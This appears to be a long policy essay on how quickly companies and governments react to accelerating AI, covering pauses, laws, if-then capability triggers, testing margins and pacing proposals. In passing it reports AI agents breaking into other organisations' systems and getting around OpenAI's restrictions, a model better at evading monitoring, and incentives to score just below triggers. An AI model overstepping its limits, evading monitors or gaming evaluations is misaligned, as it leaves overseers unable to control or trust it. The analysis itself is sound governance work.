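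*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have switched from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred others are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. But smaller experiments continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the lost time.

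Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when its security is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the same critic believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

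The delay is therefore probably real, though "proactive" needs some qualification. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year, and the company had seen what happened at OpenAI. It may not have been reacting to any particular incident, but it made the decision after many incidents that summer.

### How long the laws took

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused mainly on particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers added such rules during negotiations. They reached a political agreement in December 2023.

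Implementation took the remaining 32 months, about half of the total. The Act came into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply on the same day. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers took eight months to delay the rules, compared with more than three years to pass them. Adaptive planners should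 change a plan when its assumptions fail, but here the change made the reaction slower.

American states moved faster with narrower laws. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one exactly a year later. The new law took effect after three months and requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Lawmakers chose that delay, which accounts for more than half of New York's 22 months.

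These reporting rules would probably not have closed the gap in the Medicare case. California defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly by death, injury or the risk of catastrophe. Its deadline applies to reports made to Californian officials, so a company could meet it without telling anyone in Australia.

Illinois has dealt with more ordinary harms. Its law against discriminatory AI in employment took effect almost three years after the bill was introduced. The delay seriously harmed some applicants, but correction was still possible. The state was quicker with a 2025 law that stops companies from offering AI as a therapist, which took effect as soon as the governor signed it.

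The years in the table are how long governments took to create a power. Using an existing power may take far less time, as it did in past crises. The EU's enforcement powers became available about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face because the Commission had started work five years earlier. But a government may also hesitate to use a power it already has, as the Welsh government did in October 2020.

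### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The signing came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. The accord was far quicker than any of the laws, partly because it did not need a majority in Congress. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

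Auditors might still find problems that a company has missed, and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. The accord is most useful for harms that the companies want to avoid, such as model theft. It is less reliable when a safeguard would make a company lose its lead, because a company that breaks its promise then gains an advantage over those that keep theirs.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

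AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in Parliament in September, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that by 22 September Burnham was planning to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Within another week, several heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier AI, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, had urged quicker pressure on the companies.

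The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November. As quoted in The Straits Times, they wrote that recursive self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

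The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" about the second claim, and they wrote "could" rather than "will". Their third claim is easier to defend because it concerns only what researchers have failed to show. It is still enough to justify some precautions, just as an engineer who can't show that a bridge will hold a heavier lorry can keep the lorry off without proving that the bridge would collapse.

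Burnham made the warning public the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. These are mostly inexpensive preparations, like the extra research Dutch planners ordered when they saw weak signs of faster sea-level rise.

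The main remedy, a "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants countries to sign at a summit, will take much longer. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until then and wants work to begin at once. But he had already chosen in September to work through the G20, and the letter didn't lead to an earlier deadline. If capability doubles every four months, it will be about eight times as high when the leaders meet.

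They may not agree even then. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is defensible because most leading AI companies are American, and a British law alone would do little to slow them. But it also delays the domestic law until after the international negotiations, which are the slowest part of the plan. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain could make transparency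 a condition of operating there without asking for the companies' permission. Such a rule could at least give the government earlier warning.

### Incidents and trends

OpenAI could react quickly to its incidents because each had a date, a responsible company and something to switch off. The company could confirm the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision itself, with almost immediate effect. A trend has no comparable date that prompts action, because one more day of progress never makes much difference and waiting until tomorrow rarely looks reckless.

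The acceleration at Anthropic is an example. METR dates it from October 2025 but could report it only on 5 November 2026. The institute wrote its letter 24 days later, and Burnham spoke the day after that. The prime minister's warning came about 13 months after the acceleration began, and more than nine tenths of that time passed before outsiders had METR's figures. Governments could hardly have acted on the measured speed before then, though better evidence might not have moved them much sooner, since others had warned of rapid progress in the meantime.

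Politics is also slow by design, since politicians have to hear objections and win votes. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison fits lawmaking better than it fits the British government's first response, which took a day. It also leaves out how long Amodei's own industry withheld some of the relevant evidence.

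Reactions to incidents tend to be narrow. After the cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack and a wider review of departments' defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which an earlier government had announced in July 2024, still hadn't passed. It also didn't clearly cover government services, and ministers promised only to review whether it should. Such measures could prevent another outage but would do little about AI that improves itself.

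Incidents can also mislead people about a trend. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but IBTimes UK notes that Burnham gave no breakdown of the figures. Some of the increase may have come from organisations looking harder for AI after a frightening few weeks.

### Whether the incidents changed conduct

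OpenAI's behaviour changed over the summer. Its September pause came sooner after the incident than the August one and covered more of its work. A few days later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, before the public could use the model. This is the best evidence that a company learned from its incidents, because OpenAI acted before harm occurred. Anthropic's decision to move engineers into security work also suggests that it learned from incidents.

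OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but another agent still got around its restrictions two months after the company traced the Hugging Face attack. The company may have fixed the specific weaknesses it found without fixing whatever led its agents to overstep their limits. The September incident was much smaller, which could mean the controls were improving, but two incidents are too few to tell.

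The incidents also changed the companies' security more than their pace of development. While the companies were pausing and apologising, METR's investigators found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders joined Amodei in asking for restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. They proposed no way to enforce those limits.

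Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's security by January, according to UA.News. An extension would be much better evidence of a change in conduct than the first six weeks, because it would be expensive for a company with rivals only a few months behind and new shareholders to answer to.

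## Triggers fixed in advance

Planners fix triggers in advance to save the time that institutions lose arguing about whether to act. They agree on a warning sign and a response while nothing is urgent, so that they only have to carry out the response when the sign appears. In England in early 2020, officials took far longer to accept the evidence than to decide on a lockdown. A fixed trigger can also shorten the time officials take to accept the evidence, if it specifies what evidence is enough. It can't shorten the time a safeguard takes to build or to start working.

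### From a threshold to a halt

The AI companies' version is the if-then commitment. In a 2024 essay on the subject, Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a company has such a model, then it must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. A complete commitment has five parts:

1. A capability threshold, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
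2. A test that shows how close a model is, for example by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine.
3. A safety margin, so that the alarm goes off at a lower score than the dangerous one.
4. A required safeguard, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.
5. A halt, meaning what the company stops doing if the safeguard isn't ready.

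Many published policies lack some of these parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of twelve policies METR compared in 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine specified how often to test, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

A company could also base its trigger on risk. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that other industries do this, while AI companies have mostly used capabilities. For an attack of a given type, Anterola and colleagues define the expected yearly harm as

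expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $2 million in damage, or $20 million in total. If a new model raises the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total rises to $120 million, so the model adds $100 million. If the company gives the model only to vetted customers and this cuts the exposure to a tenth, it adds perhaps $10 million. A risk threshold takes this difference into account, unlike a capability threshold, which depends only on what the model can do.

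People care about risk more than capability, but risk is much harder to measure. One estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the yearly cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra billion dollars of damage, enough to count as a catastrophe under California's AI law, would be too small to detect within that range. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk estimates to choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

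### How large the margin has to be

The margin between the alarm level and the threshold has to cover growth during the reaction time, as in the earlier trigger formula, plus growth between tests, because a model may pass the alarm level the day after a test. If a company tests every six months and needs three more to prepare its safeguards, nine months can pass between the model reaching the alarm level and the safeguards being ready. For a capability that doubles every four months, the company has to set the alarm at about a fifth of the threshold. With monthly tests, it could set the alarm at half the threshold.

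Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made this calculation explicit. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and set the alarm at one sixth of the threshold. A model just under the alarm at one test would reach at most two thirds of the threshold by the next. The remaining third left room for improvements that don't come from more compute, such as better tools. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch those improvements.

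Anthropic later lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in the companies' frameworks, quotes the rule. It counts calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure the improvements. A fixed interval rests on an unstated assumption about how fast models improve. At a seven-month doubling time, a model becomes 1.8 times as capable in six months. At four months the multiple is 2.8, and at 89 days it is more than four. To keep the original margin when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, Anthropic would have had to test about every three and a half months.

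Google DeepMind's evaluators set the alert level in their early-warning tests so that an alert goes off if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This is the right principle, but the evaluators still have to guess how fast the next models will improve.

A trigger fixed in advance can fail if capabilities rise faster than expected between tests. OpenAI's models scored 27% on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. If a company had set its trigger at 50% and tested every six months, its models could have gone from well below the trigger to far above it between tests.

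### What the three frameworks require

The table summarises the main triggers of three companies. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the cyber wording. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 definitions to its newest model in September 2026.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this without help against many well-protected systems, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
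| AI research | Dramatically faster progress because of AI | AI has substantially accelerated progress | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pauses only under certain conditions | Holds back release until an internal review accepts the safety argument | High: no release. Critical: no further development |

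Anthropic's previous policy said that AI cyberattacks might need a threshold but left the question undecided. The February policy dropped cyberattacks as a category. The company still tests its models for hacking skills, but it isn't required to act on the results.

OpenAI's trigger is a capability, while Google DeepMind's is closer to a risk threshold because it depends on additional harm. A model can therefore count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, especially if only a few customers can use it. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level.

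Some of the research triggers take effect late by design. *Silent Revision* quotes an earlier threshold for AI that "can or has been used" to accelerate development substantially. Google DeepMind's later version applies only once AI "has been used" that way. A test can show what a model can do before anyone relies on it, but the new threshold isn't met until the acceleration has happened.

One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement has the same problem. It requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that AI had met the definition. The other definition, an AI research scientist better than any human, can give earlier notice, so the delay matters less if OpenAI tests well for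 such a system.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. If a government had taken the High rating as its signal and needed two years to react, it would have been ready in February 2028, 17 months after OpenAI had reached the next level.

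In both cases, OpenAI acted before it was sure. It rated the February model High as a precaution. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

This practice lowers the trigger by requiring precautions when evaluators can't show that a model is safe, even if they haven't shown that it is dangerous. For Astra, the precaution gained 25 days, the time between the August announcement and the firm conclusion. That helps a company that can tighten its controls in a week, but it would barely help a legislature. The practice also guards against tests that understate a model's ability, if evaluators know how unreliable their tests are.

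The Critical rating delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of its new controls, strengthened its safeguards, and began releasing the model two days after the September announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, without the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI gave a later Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, so the restriction addresses a serious danger.

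OpenAI's framework called for a halt at Critical only until the company had defined adequate safeguards, and OpenAI both writes that standard and judges whether it has met it. The commitment worked in the sense that a rating led to stronger protection within weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether that protection was sufficient, or whether OpenAI would have accepted a long halt if it wasn't.

The next category to reach High was AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, placed all three new models below that level. A little over four months later, on 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it is "deploying externally", in a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the level earlier.

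OpenAI tested the model in two stages. In the first, the model looked for the causes of failed experiments and wrote fast code for an OpenAI chip. In the second, it did larger research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Two stages make sense for the same reason that Dutch planners distinguish weak signals from strong ones.

The High rating led to some safeguards before the model was used more widely inside OpenAI, which matters because self-improvement happens there. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems better, and built a central monitor called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that these measures would be enough when it mattered most. The model was also better than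 its predecessor at evading some of the monitoring that these measures rely on.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026, though no rule required it to.

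A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if other companies adopt similar protections. But a pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when several companies are racing, which is also when there is least time to correct a mistake. If one company uses its exception, the others also have a reason to use theirs.

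Other promises have changed in less obvious ways. *Silent Revision* quotes an earlier Meta rule against releasing a model if tests showed a high risk of catastrophe. A later version allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. This may be just as safe if the safeguards work. But anyone could have checked whether Meta had released a high-risk model, whereas judging whether its safeguards are good enough takes detailed evidence from inside the company.

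Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how a fixed trigger can become disputed as a company approaches it. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it had updated this threshold, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report. An update can make a vague threshold clearer, but by early November Anthropic was warning investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #193*, 2026).

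A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects that judgement, citing METR's investigation. But METR's range extended well to either side of a doubling, so if the threshold were twice the old pace, even the best available measurement couldn't have shown whether the model had crossed it. Agreeing on a trigger in advance had changed the argument from what to do to whether the trigger had been met. That is some progress, but it saves little time if settling the new question takes just as long.

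### Making triggers checkable and binding

Outsiders often can't verify whether a company has reached a threshold, because companies rely on private tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for describing biological and chemical tests. So companies with similar-sounding policies can behave very differently without anyone being able to prove it.

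Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum trigger, measured the same way at every company, that independent auditors could check. Companies could still set stricter triggers. For AI research, auditors would measure the pace of progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The proposal is compatible with the wording all three companies use, but it shares a weakness with Google DeepMind's revised wording, because auditors can detect a break in the trend only after it has happened.

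A shared measure also needs a sensible threshold. *Silent Revision* quotes xAI as saying it would release a system if it was dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it met that standard, but few people would consider the standard demanding.

Auditors also need access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They will have a secure place to work, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Besides making the results more credible, this arrangement could save time. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, during which a capability that doubles every four months grows by about 55%. Assessors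 already on site who know the systems could confirm sooner that a threshold had been crossed. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation and can't order it to stop anything.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Laws can make promises harder to abandon. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and, if they change it materially, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This works well against silent revisions but less well against open ones, because the company still writes its own triggers and can relax them if it explains why. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the value of a few weeks' lead over competitors.

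A stronger law would set the triggers itself, but a threshold that makes sense when the law is written may be far too high or too low by the time it applies. Legislators could put the duty to act in the law and leave the threshold to a regulator that can revise it quickly.

Even if a threshold has legal force, someone has to decide that a company has crossed it, and that person may hesitate. The remaining option is to make the response automatic, like the rule that paused share futures for five seconds in 2010. At all three companies, officials still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. An automatic rule could make permission to continue a training run expire on a fixed date unless an outside assessor renewed it. The run would then stay stopped until the assessor renewed permission, so the company would have a reason to produce its evidence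 quickly.

Automatic rules work best when a false alarm does little harm. A monitor like Control Room could stop an agent's task for an hour many times a day, because each stop does little harm. But stopping a company's largest training run for a month could cost a lot of money, and a company that expected this would have a strong incentive to make its models score just below the trigger. Rules with more drastic automatic responses therefore depend more on tests that neither the company nor the model can manipulate.

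### When to reopen the whole plan

Sarma and colleagues, in their report for the research organisation RAND, recommend a less drastic measure, the reassessment trigger. They also say that governments can adjust policies for workers after seeing jobs disappear, but should base safety and security measures on what AI can do and whether existing defences still work. This fits the distinction between repairable and irreversible harm, since a retraining scheme can still help some workers if it starts late.

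They give two examples of events that should make planners revise any strategy that assumes AI will advance slowly:

- AI systems show that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first trigger has probably been met if "several weeks" means how long the work would take a person, rather than how long the model runs. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and network drivers. A skilled programmer would almost certainly need much longer than several weeks for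 the same work.

This was one success that the company chose to publicise, and a prototype is easier to build than a system people can rely on. A stricter planner could wait for METR's measure, on which the best reported result is about one working week. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach two weeks within four months of that result and four weeks within eight. The strict and loose readings therefore differ by well under a year, less time than many governments would need to carry out a new plan.

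Whether the second trigger has been met depends on what counts as automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, which would be far above the threshold if writing code were the same as doing research. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gives a more demanding measure, the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. An S-shaped curve through those two points would pass 50% in October. Two points are very weak evidence, especially since Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, but the trigger may have been met without anyone outside the company knowing.

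METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. That figure covers only the increase in speed, so people could still have done most of the research.

Planners don't need to be certain that a trigger has been met, because a false alarm leads only to a review. A single plausible sign of either one should be enough to reopen a strategy that assumes slow progress. But the examples don't specify who has to carry out the review or how soon. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, well before a threshold is crossed, governments need to know who will act and with what authority and resources. A government that has chosen its triggers but not its reviewers will spend the first part of its warning time finding reviewers.

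## Slowing development to lengthen the warning

If institutions can't react faster, planners can try to slow the growth of the danger. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. With a 12-month reaction time, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight raises the latest safe trigger from 1/8 of the threshold to about 1/3. Cutting the reaction time to six months instead would have the same effect.

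A slowdown lengthens the warning only if it is in force between the trigger and the threshold. If a company postpones a training run before the trigger, the trigger and the threshold both come later, and the time between them stays the same. Governments can use the postponement to prepare, but only if they already see a reason to. If governments need 12 months to react after the trigger, a complete halt for six of those months would help as much as halving the speed of development for all 12. Either way, developers would make six months of normal progress, and capability would double one and a half times.

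Slower growth also makes the danger easier to measure, because capability rises less between tests. If capability doubles every eight months, it grows 1.7-fold in six months, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every four. But a 12-month reaction time would still be slightly too long to hold capability at a chosen level by repeated correction, since the limit for simple feedback would be 11.5 months.

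### What the proposals would limit

Four proposals appeared in the second half of 2026. In July, AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation written as a scenario. Amodei proposed three steps in September and outlined a law in November. Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well models predict text.

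| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Plan A | Progress towards superintelligence | The US and Chinese governments | In the scenario, the delay lasts until 2040 |
| Amodei | Using a new model to build its successor; training or releasing models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Embedded evaluators, licensed testers and a government agency | The waiting period runs out after 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends it; otherwise, better safeguards |
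| Pachocki | Models beyond an agreed score | Not stated | A milestone in monitoring AI, not yet defined |

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Signing doesn't commit anyone to slowing development, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now can all sign, which helps explain the long list of names.

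Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is far more ambitious. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads the plan as an argument for a treaty on computing power, because voluntary promises by companies would not be enough. If AI took about 14 years to make the progress it would otherwise make in four, a four-month doubling time would become 14 months on average. A government with a 12-month reaction time could then wait to start responding until AI reached 55% of the threshold. But the group has moved its forecasts much earlier since July, so governments would have to agree sooner than the scenario assumes to gain the full ten years.

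In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it to improve alignment. He wants companies to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

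Under his November outline, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. If each generation of models takes four months and doubles capability, and no work on the next generation happens during the wait, a 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about seven months. The safe trigger for a 12-month reaction would then rise from 12.5% of the threshold to 30%, compared with about 15% for a 14-day wait.

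The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule's main advantage is that it limits acceleration. Even if AI cut the research for each generation from four months to one, a 90-day wait would keep generations about four months apart, provided each needed the previous model's help. The wait also has to be long enough for someone to study the new model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within the 90-day wait but not Anthropic's 14 days.

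To slow development, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that his essay suggests no values for them. This part of his plan uses triggers fixed in advance, so it also depends on tests that can show when a model has reached one.

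### A limit based on prediction

Pachocki's measure shows how well a model has learned, during pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives each possible token a probability. The score, log-perplexity, is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Lower scores mean better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores on its own private code, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean), and GPT-4 about 40%.

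At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until people can monitor AI well enough. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he named no first limit or starting date.

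A company can measure log-perplexity before it releases a model, and the score reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. But it doesn't capture abilities that models gain after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A log-perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between with reasoning models.

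Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. If one model divides a program into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.8, and another divides it into 800 and scores 1.0, both have a total of 800 and predict the program equally well, even though the second score looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by the text's length in bytes. Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819, which can be compared with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the same private code. Other companies would need a shared set of test data that none of them had trained on.

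### Being able to stop later

Slowing now costs money and progress immediately. Building the ability to stop later is much cheaper, and someone who thinks today's models are safe can still support it. It requires at least three things beforehand:

- Records of computing use. An authority has to know who owns large numbers of AI chips, where they are and which large training runs are under way.
- Inspection. Someone has to be able to enter a data centre or a company and check that the records are true.
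- Legal authority. An official needs the power to order a stop, and companies need permission to agree on one. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Suppose it takes 18 months to set all this up and one month to use it. If a danger doubles every four months, a government that has already done the setup can wait until the danger reaches 84% of the threshold, while one that hasn't must start at about 4%. The American order to land all aircraft in 2001 was quick because the groundwork was already in place. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, countries may be unable to coordinate at all or may have to use much worse methods.

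Preparing to stop can become an excuse for never stopping. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* made this criticism of OpenAI's promise to become more careful as its models became more powerful. The essay compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a threat, and asked whether there would be a single, easily noticed moment when it did. Developers with the power to stop therefore need to define what would trigger a stop and make someone responsible for ordering it.

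OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

### Rivals and the limits of a lead

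A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Google, for example, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

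The same problem exists between countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose they are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep going. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made progress that would have taken nine months at full speed, so the slowdown has gained nine months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same amount, because a country acting alone can gain no more time than its lead.

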